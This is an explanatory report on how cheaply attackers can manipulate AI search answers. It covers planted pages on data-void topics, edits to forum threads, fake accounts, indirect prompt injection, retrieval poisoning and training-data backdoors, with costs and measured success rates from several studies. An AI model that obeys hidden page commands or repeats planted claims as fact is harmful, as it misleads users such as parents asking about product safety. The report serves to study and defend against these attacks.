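# Low-budget manipulation of AI search: what an attacker can achieve with cheap domains, social media posts and edits to public pages

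## How AI search turns web pages into an answer

In AI search, a language model reads web pages and writes a single answer from them, usually with links to some of the pages as citations. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews all offer it. The pages come from the open web, where almost anyone can publish, so an attacker may be able to change an answer without breaking into anything, using only a cheap domain, a forum post or an edit to a public page. Whether this works depends on how the system turns pages into an answer.

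Since the 1990s, site owners have tried to climb the rankings of ordinary search engines, some by making better pages and some with spam such as keyword stuffing and rings of sites that link to each other. This practice, search engine optimization (SEO), is now an industry worth more than $80 billion a year, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). In 2024 Aggarwal and colleagues named the AI version generative engine optimization (GEO), in a paper on how rewriting a page changes its visibility in answers written from a fixed set of sources. The term covers both honest editing and deception. In a later benchmark described in *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), most GEO methods proved useless or harmful, while conventional SEO still worked.

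### One question, step by step

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, open with an invented case that is handy for following the process. A parent asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. The seller made the name up, and every page about it on the web is the seller's own work. (A topic with little or no reliable content is a data void.)

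The system may answer without searching. In OpenAI's current tool for developers, the model decides whether to search based on the content of the question, according to OpenAI's documentation. It would probably need to search to answer a question about Ulvexa, since its training data should contain nothing under that name.

If an AI assistant does search the web, it rarely sends the question as typed. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, based on the results, search for one compound by its code name. Google calls its version "query fan-out". For example, a question about a weedy lawn becomes several simultaneous searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention.

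It is hard to predict how a chatbot will rewrite a question into search queries. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic behind ChatGPT's web version between March and July 2026. In the GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant runs where they could see the queries, no query exactly matched the user's wording. Chen and Koudas put 651 questions about home internet to the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and found that it kept 43% of the question's words. Its queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by only 2.7%. This unpredictability is inconvenient for an attacker on most topics, but it hardly matters for Ulvexa, because any sensible rewrite keeps the one unusual word, and searching for that word leads to the seller.

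The AI system then retrieves pages through a search engine. The engine answers from an index, its stored record of pages that its crawler has visited, so it can't return a page that hasn't been crawled. Google's AI features can show a page only if it is in Google's index and eligible to appear with a snippet, the short text under a search result. OpenAI runs its own crawler and also sends queries to outside search providers. In the traces that Jiang and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 pages per question. The pages varied between runs, and when the researchers asked the same question 20 times, 44.5% of the pages appeared only once. The retrieved pages can also differ from Google's top results. Of the pages that GPT-5.4 nano retrieved for Chen and Koudas, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries.

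The search system drops some results before the model writes anything. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reranker, a component that scores the retrieved pages for relevance and credibility. Google uses its ordinary ranking systems and spam filters for this. Outsiders can see very little of this step. A relevance score can only help the Ulvexa seller, whose pages match the query best. A credibility score might exclude a week-old domain, but there is no better page to replace it.

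The model then writes the answer and cites pages it has just retrieved. All 22,315 page links that Chen and Koudas checked for ChatGPT had come from its own search. GPT-5.4 nano cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list of results and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Part of this gap comes from reading order, since the same source was cited in 60% of answers when shown first and 43% when shown last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not show this order effect.

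Models also write from memory. In the home-internet questions, 46% of the brands that ChatGPT brought up on its own had no cited page behind them. Models have no memory of Ulvexa, and the closest comparison in Chen and Koudas's data is a second market of small software vendors that ChatGPT's model barely knew. When a cited third-party page named one of these vendors, the odds that the answer also named it were 39.7 times higher, compared with 4.2 times higher for the internet providers. This is a correlation, but it fits the obvious explanation that the model relies on retrieved pages when it has no prior information about a name.

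### Snippets and full pages

How much of a page the model receives varies, and often it is only the snippet. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, a search with Amazon's tool returns titles, links and snippets, and a separate fetch retrieves the stored content of one page. OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page and search for a phrase inside it.

A small piece of planted text makes up a larger share of a search snippet than of a full page. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, a typical snippet had about 25 words. Three open-source research agents received only these snippets from Reddit by default, because Reddit blocks simple page requests. Thirteen words added to such a snippet would make up about a third of what the model reads from that thread. A full thread had about 1,000 words, so even a planted passage of 130 words was a small part of it.

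The planted passage lost only some of its effect when the agents read full pages instead of snippets. The team altered search results in transit, without changing Reddit itself, and targeted the three forum or social media pages that came up most often for each topic. When the agents received altered snippets, 42% to 62% of their reports named the planted product, depending on the agent. When they received full threads, the range was 30% to 53%. The passage was ten times longer in the full-thread test, which must have offset some of the dilution, and all three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by late 2026.

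ChatGPT's own snippets can be much longer than 25 words. Jiang and colleagues found that about 17% of the snippets from cited pages had 500 characters or more, compared with 2% of those from uncited pages. They do not treat length as the cause of citation, since long snippets may come from a different kind of source. A snippet of any length leaves out the rest of the page. A parent who clicked through to the Ulvexa site might notice that the "research summary" sits above a checkout button, but a model working only from the snippet could not.

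### Deep-research agents

A deep-research agent is an AI search system that splits a question into many web searches and writes a long report with citations. There is no sharp line between these agents and ordinary AI search. Microsoft, for example, offers developers three settings: a quick one that passes the user's words straight to the search tool, an "agentic" one in which the model can keep searching depending on the results, and deep research for extended investigations.

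STORM, one of the agents in the Cornell tests, questions a topic from three perspectives over three turns each and collects about 28 different pages per question. Co-STORM, a related system, has several agents hold a conversation and saves what they cite in shared notes. Planted text therefore has more than one chance to be included, because if any turn cites it, it stays in the notes and can appear in the final report.

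Consumer products now search this way too. In the traces of Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Thinking, a ChatGPT mode that reasons at length before answering, averaged about 12 queries over three rounds and retrieved about 74 pages. GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 1.5 queries. In the later rounds, 55% of queries restricted the search to a named website, up from 25% in the first round.

Running more searches may protect against manipulation when a topic is well covered. On Ulvexa, twelve queries all return material by the same author, so the extra searches help only if the model treats the absence of any doctor, regulator or newspaper from the results as a finding in itself.

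### What a single answer leaves out

A list of links would have given the parent some warning. Guerra and colleagues note that in a case like this, the results page shows an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, with no reputable source among them. A written answer presents the same material in a few confidently worded paragraphs with an even tone, and three citations look like three sources that agree, even when one person wrote them all.

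The reader also sees little of what the model read but did not cite. GPT-5.4 nano consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. ChatGPT has a Sources button, and OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. This check can catch a model misreading its sources, but a page that the seller wrote to support the answer will pass it.

A model can supply the missing cue by adding a warning to its answer, for instance that it found no independent information. Guerra and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on planted pages about invented topics, and a warning accompanied 26.8% of the planted content that the models cited or used. The experiment examined only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether readers are worse off than with a list of links, though that is plausible.

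### The ladder of outcomes

"Manipulating AI search" can therefore mean any of a series of steps, from getting a page into an index to getting a parent to buy something.

| Rung | In the Ulvexa case |
|---|---|
| Indexed | A search engine has stored the seller's page |
| Retrieved | A search returns the page to the AI system |
| Cited | The answer links to the page |
| Mentioned | The answer's text contains the seller's claims |
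| Endorsed | The answer tells the parent that Ulvexa is safe |
| Acted on | The parent buys it |

Retrieval covers two events, placement and exposure, and the first can happen without the second. Placement means that the page containing the attacker's text is among the search results, and exposure means that the results include the text itself. On the seller's site, the two nearly always occur together. But if the text is a comment deep in someone else's forum thread, the search may return the thread with a snippet that omits the comment.

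An answer that repeats the name "Ulvexa" doesn't prove that the AI used a particular page, because the parent typed that name. Researchers get around this by planting invented phrases, names or numbers, called markers, that could only have come from their page.

An answer can link to a page without using anything from it, or use a claim from a page without linking to it. Linked pages also vary in how much they influence the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) compared 602 prompts across platforms and found that Perplexity cited about 16 pages per prompt and ChatGPT about 7, but ChatGPT's answers followed each cited page far more closely. The paper's score is based on shared wording and on how much of the answer refers to the page, so answers with fewer sources will tend to score higher anyway.

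Studies of manipulation measure success at different stages, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. In the Cornell team's supplement experiment on Co-STORM, for example, the planted text reached the agent for 21.5% of 460 questions, the agent cited it in its notes for 21.1%, and the report named the fictitious compound for 10%. Counting only the runs in which the text reached the agent, the last figure rises to 46.5%. The 10% may overstate how often reports endorsed the compound, because any report that named it counted, even one that warned against it.

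The studies also define "cited" differently. Guerra and colleagues require an answer to contain both the planted content and a link to it, while Liu and colleagues require only the link. Guerra and colleagues report success in 31% of their tests: 28.6% "cited", 1.0% "used" and 1.4% "listed". Liu and colleagues posted 27 articles on nine public platforms in April 2026 and collected 1,004 answers over a week; 17.5% linked to an article and 7.5% contained a marker. By Liu's definitions, about 30% of Guerra's tests produced a link and just under 30% produced the planted content.

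A gap remains after that conversion, but it is weak evidence about which method works better because the questions differed. All of Guerra's questions contained the planted terms or framing, and their topics were chosen because almost nothing else had been written about them. Liu's set included an opinion topic that many people had already written about. Liu and colleagues also report much higher rates for their invented concept, 62.9% for links and 32.2% for markers, but these cover only answers collected after a platform had first cited one of their posts. They warn against comparing these rates with those for the full week.

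None of the three teams measured whether people act on what the AI writes. Guerra's and Liu's experiments end with the text of the answer, and the Cornell experiment ends with the text of the report, so it is unknown how many parents would buy the supplement.

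## What the low-budget attacker has, knows and pays

The Ulvexa seller is a low-budget attacker, someone who can publish on the open web for tens to hundreds of dollars but has no access to the AI model, its instructions or the search index. Security researchers usually set out such assumptions in a threat model, a list of what the attacker can do, see and gain. A success rate means little without a threat model, because an attack that works nine times in ten is no threat if it needs access that nobody outside the company has.

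### Powers and limits

The seller can register a domain, build a site on it and submit its pages to Google through a free tool for site owners. They can also open accounts on public platforms and post there, or edit pages that accept changes from almost anyone, such as most Wikipedia articles. Some of this may break a platform's rules.

The seller can see what any user sees, so they can put the same question to a search engine or an AI tool many times and note which pages keep coming back. Some systems reveal more. Guerra and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's web interface exposed its detailed internal search queries and reported this to OpenAI as a vulnerability. Anyone can run their own copy of an open-source research agent and log every page it retrieves. For OpenAI's and Google's commercial deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues could see only the pages cited in the reports.

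The seller can't change the search engine's ranking algorithm, the model, or the system instructions (the hidden text that guides a chatbot's behavior). They can affect rankings only as any site owner can, by publishing pages that are likely to rank well.

Attackers don't control what people ask, either. In Guerra's scenario, the seller claims on a parents' forum that only Ulvexa helped their child and urges others to look it up. The researchers call this priming. Their experiment begins after priming has worked, so it doesn't test what happens when a parent asks which supplements are safe for children. Priming takes time and can fail, and Guerra's success rates don't include that risk.

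Attackers' goals also differ. Guerra and colleagues count an attack as successful if the page's content or link appears anywhere in the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a research report to name a product but doesn't want to spoil the rest, which makes sense because an otherwise sound report gives the reader less reason to be suspicious. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, use a stricter test that requires endorsement.

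### Four studies and their assumptions

In these three studies and the one by Liu and colleagues, the attacker has no access to the model or the search engine. The studies differ in how much of the attacker's remaining work they assume is already done.

| | Guerra and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker publishes | One new web page per topic | Articles from ordinary accounts on public platforms | Text added to existing forum and social media pages | One to three fake pages per question |
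| How it reaches the AI | Live web search | Live web search | Real search results, with the text inserted on the way to the agent | Fake pages replace the top one or three of up to ten results |
| What the study takes for granted | People already ask about the planted topic | The attacker knows which sites each AI tool tends to cite | The text stays online and the search engine picks it up | The search engine returns the attacker's pages |
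| What counts as success | The answer uses, cites or lists the page | The answer links to an article or contains a marker | The report names the target | The answer recommends the target |

Chen and colleagues make the assumption most generous to the attacker, which they call "placement success". The search engine always returns at least one of the attacker's pages for the user's question and for the agent's likely follow-up searches. Only off-topic searches return none. To enforce this, the team ran the agents against a stand-in search engine that served stored Google results with the fake pages swapped in.

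This is generous because placement is where a cheap attack often fails. In Guerra's experiment, new pages that nobody had submitted to Google never appeared in an answer. Zhang's planted text reached the agents in only 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent, even though it was on the page that came up most often for each topic. Chen's success rates leave this step out, so the overall rate is Chen's rate multiplied by the chance of placement. If an attacker gets a page into the results for one question in ten, a 30% success rate after placement becomes 3% overall.

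The assumption suits the study, which compares how 13 models judge the same bad evidence. A live test couldn't hold the evidence constant, because search results change between runs. The team says its numbers are estimates for a controlled environment, not predictions of attack rates on the open web. The team also says GEO services make placement cheaper, but doesn't give a price.

Zhang and colleagues show their planted text only if the search returns the target page, so they don't assume that the search will find it. They assume instead that a comment would survive moderation and that the search engine would update its copy of the page. In the snippet tests, they also assume that the snippet would include the comment, which it might not. But in the tests with full threads, they put the text at the very end, the least favorable place for the attacker.

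The researchers also had better information than their threat model requires. The attacker in that model finds targets by typing questions into a search engine, but the researchers chose theirs from logs of the agents' own searches. This is realistic for an open-source agent, which the attacker can run, but less realistic for a commercial agent that hides what it retrieves.

Liu and colleagues describe two levels of attacker. A Tier 1 attacker opens accounts by hand and posts normally. A Tier 2 attacker uses commercial tools to coordinate posts, generate fake engagement such as upvotes, and "warm up" accounts with enough ordinary activity to look established. The team's own articles were all Tier 1. Their evidence on Tier 2 comes from vendors' advertising and a single $14 purchase, so the study doesn't show how much the extra effort adds.

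Guerra's study is a strict test of retrieval because a live search engine had to surface the attacker's pages without help. The attacker also gets only one page per topic, and Guerra and coauthors expect that several pages on different sites would do better. The study is generous to the attacker in assuming that people are already asking about the planted topic.

### Stronger attacks

Some attackers can write directly into the collection of documents that an AI system searches. Many companies have assistants that answer from an internal store of manuals or records, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, in which a few planted passages made such a system repeat false information chosen by the attacker. But the attacker first needs permission to add documents, which Zhang and colleagues consider unrealistic for many private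 or curated collections. On the open web, anyone can add a page, but a search may not return it.

An attacker can also hide instructions where human readers of a web page won't see them, such as a command telling the AI to recommend Ulvexa. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It costs no more than an ordinary page, so a low-budget attacker could try it, but it works only if the model follows a stranger's command.

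Models now rarely obey commands hidden in web pages. Chen and colleagues tried hidden commands on 13 models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, with 44 questions each, and only 2 of the 572 runs ended in a recommendation. When they hid false evidence in the same places, written as plain statements of fact, the number rose to 14, 8 of them on Gemini 3 Flash. The models seem to have learned to ignore commands in web pages much better than they have learned to doubt claims. This helps the low-budget attacker, who has no need to hide the claims.

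### The training-data route

An attacker could also try to influence a model through its training. Developers train models on huge collections of web text, so a page published today might end up in a future model's training data. Guerra's and Liu's teams exclude this route from their studies, but two pieces of research suggest it can be cheap.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways to poison training data. One uses expired domains. The creators of some large image collections distribute only a list of links, and each developer downloads the images later. If a domain on the list has since expired, anyone can buy it and serve different content from the old addresses. The researchers estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of either of two popular collections in 2022.

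The other method relies on the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, which are copies of its articles that it publishes regularly and many developers use for training. Articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when a particular one will be copied and edit it just before then. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but it stays in the current snapshot until Wikipedia publishes the next one. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned about 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way if there were no other defenses.

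The second piece of research, from October 2025, concerns how many documents an attacker needs. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that the number of documents needed would grow with the size of the training data.

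Writing 250 documents costs little. But the documents in that experiment taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, and no other text in the training data gave that phrase a different meaning. A false claim about a well-known product would compete with everything else people have written about the product. The experiment also doesn't show that 250 documents could make a much larger model repeat such a claim.

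This route is also a slow way to change a search answer. The developer has to collect the poisoned pages, keep them through filtering, train a model and release it, which can take many months. The attacker can't fix a mistake during that time or tell whether the attack worked until the model is released. Even then, the system may search the web and find newer pages that contradict what the model learned. By comparison, Google took at most 48 hours to index the pages that Guerra's team submitted, and the team could check the answers every day.

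Targeting training data might make more sense for well-known brands, which models often mention without searching. For Ulvexa, a web page is faster, and the seller can rewrite it whenever they don't like the answers.

### Domains, accounts and engagement

A new domain costs a few dollars. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's domain names, reports in *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) that domains used in phishing (fake sites that steal passwords and other data) cost $4.71 on average to register, compared with $8.62 for harmless ones. It concludes that attackers are highly sensitive to price. The study covered more than 29,000 domains, half of them used for phishing, according to CADE's *ICANN’s new study examines attacker preferences in domain registration*.

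Domains are also easy to get. The consulting firm Interisle (2026) estimates that malicious actors bought at least 10%, and perhaps as many as 20%, of the nearly 85 million domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. An attacker can even do without buying a domain. Two of Guerra's three levels of visibility used free sites on GitHub Pages and differed only in whether the team submitted the pages to Google.

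Guerra's highest level of visibility used a domain more than six years old that other sites already linked to. Such domains are scarcer and more expensive, according to the study, but it doesn't give a price. An average price may not be useful, since an old domain's value depends on its history and on who links to it. The whole study cost $1,080 for 56 topics, or about $19 per topic. That total includes the cost of the research itself, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay.

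Fake accounts cost even less than domains. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues explain in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) that most platforms ask new users to enter a code from a text message. Vendors with large stocks of phone numbers sell access to these codes, and the team tracked their prices from July 2024 to July 2025. One verification cost an average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

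The price depends more on the country than on the platform. Across all platforms, the average was $0.10 for a British phone number, $0.26 for an American one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. In Japan, SIM cards are expensive and require photo ID. The higher price hardly protects Japanese users on most social networks, because an account registered in one country can post about another.

An account can also cost more than the advertised price, because some phone numbers fail verification. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, a buyer needs almost five attempts per account on average. Even if the vendor charges for every attempt, the account costs well under a dollar at Meta's average price.

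Ready-made accounts are also for sale. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports on an annual test by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. In late 2025, the average price of a fake account ranged from 0.8 euro cents on Instagram to 71.5 cents on the Russian network VKontakte. Accounts ready to run advertisements cost considerably more, especially on YouTube.

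The team also bought likes, comments, views, shares and followers. €10 would have bought 156,000 views on X. In a separate test with advertisements, €121 bought 17,442 fake comments, at less than one cent each.

It isn't clear how much this engagement helps an attacker in AI search. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fake upvotes could push a planted comment toward the top of a thread, where it is more likely to end up in a snippet. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The NATO test didn't include Reddit, which was the most cited site on Google AI and Grok in Liu's survey.

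### Test runs

An attacker can also test the attack before using it. Hal Triedman, one of Zhang's co-authors, told Indicator in July 2026 that the attack costs "two cents per run" and that a large evaluation would cost a couple of hundred dollars. At two cents each, running the 460 supplement questions in the Cornell study would cost about $9. Runs on a model newer than the team's GPT-4o-mini could cost more.

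An attacker can test a draft before posting it in public by inserting it into the search results on their own computer, as the Cornell team did, and seeing how an agent reacts. Testing a consumer chatbot is slower but can be free. Guerra's team used two free ChatGPT accounts. After OpenAI limited the accounts for sending too many requests, the team cut back to batches of 40 prompts, an hour apart.

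For about $30 in total, the seller could register three domains at the average phishing price, open ten accounts at 10 cents an attempt, assuming the lower of the two success rates, and run 500 tests. A language model can write the pages, as ChatGPT-5.2 did for Guerra's team. The cost would deter few people who hope to make money from a fake supplement.

### Time, account age and removal

Delay may be a bigger obstacle for the attacker than expense. Google took two days to index Guerra's submitted pages, but crawlers associated with AI companies took ten days to reach the older domain. The team collected its final answers 25 days after launch, partly to let the results settle. A supplement seller can tolerate this delay, but it could ruin an attack that depends on breaking news.

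Some platforms also restrict what new accounts can post. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 platforms and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. On 18 of the platforms, review took minutes or caused no visible delay. But a few platforms required a track record that a new account doesn't have. Reddit requires only an email address to sign up, but it restricts posting by accounts with too little karma, the points users earn from upvotes. Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, required at least 1,000 followers and an average of 50 reads per article over the past month. YouTube required 500 subscribers for text posts but not for video uploads.

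The attacker can also lose accounts. Five weeks after buying engagement, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked the 30,011 fake accounts that had delivered it. An average of 50.4% were gone, up from 13% in 2024, but the share varied greatly between platforms. The last column below gives a rough price per surviving account, calculated by dividing the price of an account by the share that survived.

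| Platform | Average price of a fake account, 2025 | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Price per surviving account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 cents | 22% | 1.0 cent |
| X | 1.3 cents | 82% | 7.2 cents |
| TikTok | 7.2 cents | 4% | 7.5 cents |
| Facebook | 8.6 cents | 39% | 14.1 cents |
| YouTube | 6.7 cents | 55% | 14.9 cents |
| Bluesky | 11.6 cents | 55% | 25.8 cents |
| VKontakte | 71.5 cents | 96% | about €18 |

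Prices are in euros. The calculation is crude because the accounts that delivered likes and comments may not be the same kind as those for sale, and an account that posts one quiet product review might last longer. Still, platforms would have to remove accounts much more thoroughly to make cheap ones expensive. X removed 82% of them, and a surviving account still cost only about seven cents. VKontakte is the only platform where the price rises enough for a small attacker to notice.

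Deleting an account or page doesn't always end its effect. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the fake accounts, but their engagement stayed active. After four weeks, all of the purchased engagement remained on Bluesky and 43% remained on X. Search engines and AI tools may also keep old copies of a page, and some AI tools kept citing Liu's articles for days after the team deleted them.

Removal hurts most when the account is hard to replace. An attacker can replace a new Instagram account for about a cent, but one who loses a Reddit account after months of earning karma has to start again or pay someone who has already put in the time.

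## New websites on topics that nobody else has covered

A low-budget attacker's simplest option is to build a website. On most subjects, thousands of better pages would outrank it, so the attacker's best chance is a subject that nobody else has written about.

### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant material is scarce, missing or "deeply problematic". One harmless example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly weather, property and phone-book sites that generate a page for every town in the country. Bing recorded only a handful of searches for it in February 2018, and Golebiewski and boyd suspect that those were their own. With a little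 search engine optimization, anyone could have put a new website on the first page of results. Fewer than 3% of Bing searches led to a second page.

A data void can be useful to honest people too. New brands often look for a name that returns no other search results, as boyd recalls in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*. The manipulators that boyd and Golebiewski studied instead surrounded a new term with material on many sites, so that a curious person would keep finding more of it.

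Golebiewski and boyd distinguish five types of data void in the 2019 edition of *Data Voids*. Guerra and colleagues built harmless versions of all five for their experiment.

Breaking news creates a void because people start searching for a place or a name before reporters have written anything reliable about it. The team's example was a page explaining why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. A strategic new term is one the manipulator makes up, like Ulvexa. One term the team invented was "algorithmic sanctuary zones", supposedly spaces where sensors and tracking are switched off.

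People keep searching for outdated terms long after writers stop using them, and search engines favor recent pages, so a new page about such a term faces little competition. The team redefined "heart balm actions", an old name for lawsuits over emotional harm, as pregnant women's claims to emotional security.

Fragmented concepts are familiar things under unfamiliar names. The team renamed two-factor authentication "dual proof login shielding", and anyone who searches for that phrase may miss what security experts have written under the usual name. Loaded questions, which Golebiewski and boyd call "problematic queries", contain a disturbing or false premise. Reliable writers may never have addressed the exact wording, so the only answers come from people who accept the premise. A mild example from the experiment is the question of why governments are using 5G towers to push people to rural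 areas.

### Getting people to search

A void is useless to an attacker unless people search for the term. Leading them to it is called priming, and it can happen almost anywhere. Golebiewski and boyd imagine someone who builds a flashy website about Harrold-Oklaunion and then mentions the town on talk radio, or edits Wikipedia to say a well-known person comes from there. Guerra and colleagues cite Francesca Tripodi's research on US church groups, where speakers urged people to look up a tax bill themselves instead of trusting mainstream coverage. People who find a page through their own search tend to believe it and forget who suggested the search.

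The man who murdered nine churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 traced his radicalization to a Google search for a phrase about crime and race. White supremacist pages filled the results because hardly anyone else used that phrase on websites at the time, according to Golebiewski and boyd.

Priming is also the part of the attack whose cost is hardest to estimate. A website costs the same whether ten people or ten thousand search for its subject, but the seller of Ulvexa has to reach every one of those people first, on forums or by advertising. The AI answer is useful even to an attacker who can already reach thousands of parents and could lie to them directly, because it looks like independent confirmation.

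Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to get people to search for a topic because a news event already has. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people on Twitter and Reddit tried to link the town's name to the left-wing movement Antifa, and within hours they had influenced the first page of search results.

An invented term can also reach people who have never heard of it. Researchers made up an eye condition called bixonimania, and in April 2024 Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT described it as real. Some of the answers responded to questions about discolored eyelids, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. If Ulvexa similarly came up when a parent asked about a symptom, its seller would attract far more people than with a forum post. Guerra's experiment doesn't measure how often this happens.

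### Fifty-six invented topics

The experiment by Guerra and colleagues is the most careful test of this route. Two team members drafted 90 ideas in business, health, law, politics and technology, and the others voted on them. To check that a topic had little or no coverage, the team asked ChatGPT-5.2 for everything it could find. They kept a topic if the model searched the web and found little or nothing. The exception was fragmented concepts, for which the search was supposed to lead back to the familiar original. They dropped "hysteria", proposed as an outdated term, because people still use it, and a made-up medical regimen because a stranger might have followed it. That left 56 topics, 10 to 12 of each type.

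ChatGPT-5.2 then wrote one page of 700 to 1,000 words on each topic, in the style of a news outlet, government blog or trade magazine. Each page contained several markers. For instance, the page about red aircraft quoted a "Prof. Benji Nato" and the "AeroColor Safety Study 2025", neither of which exists.

The researchers kept their questions short, assuming that a person who has heard a rumor remembers a phrase from it and not the whole story. They wrote a neutral, an excited and a skeptical version of each question and put all three to three AI tools. This produced nine answers per topic, or 504 in total, all collected on one day, 25 days after the pages went up. The outcome had changed since the previous day's run for 14% to 18% of topics, depending on the tool.

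Before publishing anything, the team asked ChatGPT 23 of the neutral questions. In 17 answers it denied the claim or said that no such thing existed. In the other six it connected the term to something real, and three of those also included claims without a source. Invented answers are therefore a minor problem on these topics, and most of what the team later counted as success must come from the planted pages.

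The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31%, but the rate varied widely by topic. A page about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi, supposedly a form of political branding, appeared in all nine answers. The page about 5G towers appeared in none, although it was on the team's best domain. In the team's statistical model, differences between individual topics account for nearly 37% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained, and the researchers don't know what those differences are.

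### Domain age and indexing

Where the page was hosted mattered more than anything else the attacker controlled. The table shows how many answers included it.

| Where the page was | Topics | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | ChatGPT-5.2 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain over six years old | 20 | 47 of 60 (78%) | 23 of 60 (38%) | 31 of 60 (52%) | 101 of 180 (56%) |
| Free new site, submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 9 of 63 (14%) | 27 of 63 (43%) | 19 of 63 (30%) | 55 of 189 (29%) |
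| Free new site, left for search engines to discover | 15 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 135 |

The overall figure of 31% depends on how many topics the researchers assigned to each row. They assigned fewer to the sites they expected to fail. If they had assigned more to those sites, the overall figure would have been lower for the same attack.

For a low-budget attack, 29% is the better estimate. Submitting a page to Google is free and takes minutes, so the bottom row mainly applies to beginners who don't know to do it. The top row requires a kind of site that is harder to get. The team's old domain had incoming links, indexed pages and an existing connection to Google's tool for site owners. The experiment can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of age, so someone who buys an old but neglected domain might not get the same result.

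The 29% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 21 topics, and results varied widely between them. On the free sites, a made-up startup called MoneyLedger appeared in eight of nine answers, while several other topics appeared in none. The true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

A real attacker could do better or worse than 29%. An attacker who isn't limited to one page per topic could see which pages the AI tools pick up and rewrite the rest. But the free sites were on GitHub Pages, a well-known hosting service for programmers, and a newly bought domain may not do as well. Liu and colleagues got no citations within a week from 40 posts on their own WordPress site, though a week may have been too short.

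The old domain helped with Gemini but not with ChatGPT. Gemini included the page in 78% of answers when it was on the old domain and 14% when it was on a free site. With ChatGPT, the free sites did slightly better than the old domain. This may be because the team ran Gemini with Google Search, whose ranking may favor established domains, while ChatGPT gets its results partly from elsewhere. If the pattern holds, a small attacker who cares mostly about ChatGPT users has little reason to pay for an old domain.

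The team reports the effect of hosting as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. On the old domain, the page appeared in 101 answers and was absent from 79, so the odds were 1.28. On the submitted free sites, the odds were 55 to 134, or 0.41. The odds ratio is 1.28 divided by 0.41, or 3.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The page appeared in 56% of answers when hosted on the old domain and 29% when hosted on the free sites, which is about twice as often, not 3.1 times.

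The published ratios are 17.5 for the old domain, 3.43 for the submitted free sites and 0.02 for the unsubmitted ones. They compare each kind of hosting with the average of all three, and the first two are large because the unsubmitted pages failed completely, which lowers that average. Comparing the old domain directly with the submitted sites gives a ratio of about 5. This is higher than the 3.1 from the raw counts because the regression adjusts for the other factors and gives each topic its own starting level.

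### Which voids work best

The figures below add up the team's results for each topic. The odds ratios are again relative to the average, here the average of the five types.

| Type of void | Answers that included the page | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 44 of 90 (49%) | 3.57 |
| New terms | 33 of 99 (33%) | 1.19 |
| Outdated terms | 31 of 108 (29%) | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concepts | 29 of 108 (27%) | 0.74 |
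| Loaded questions | 19 of 99 (19%) | 0.29 |

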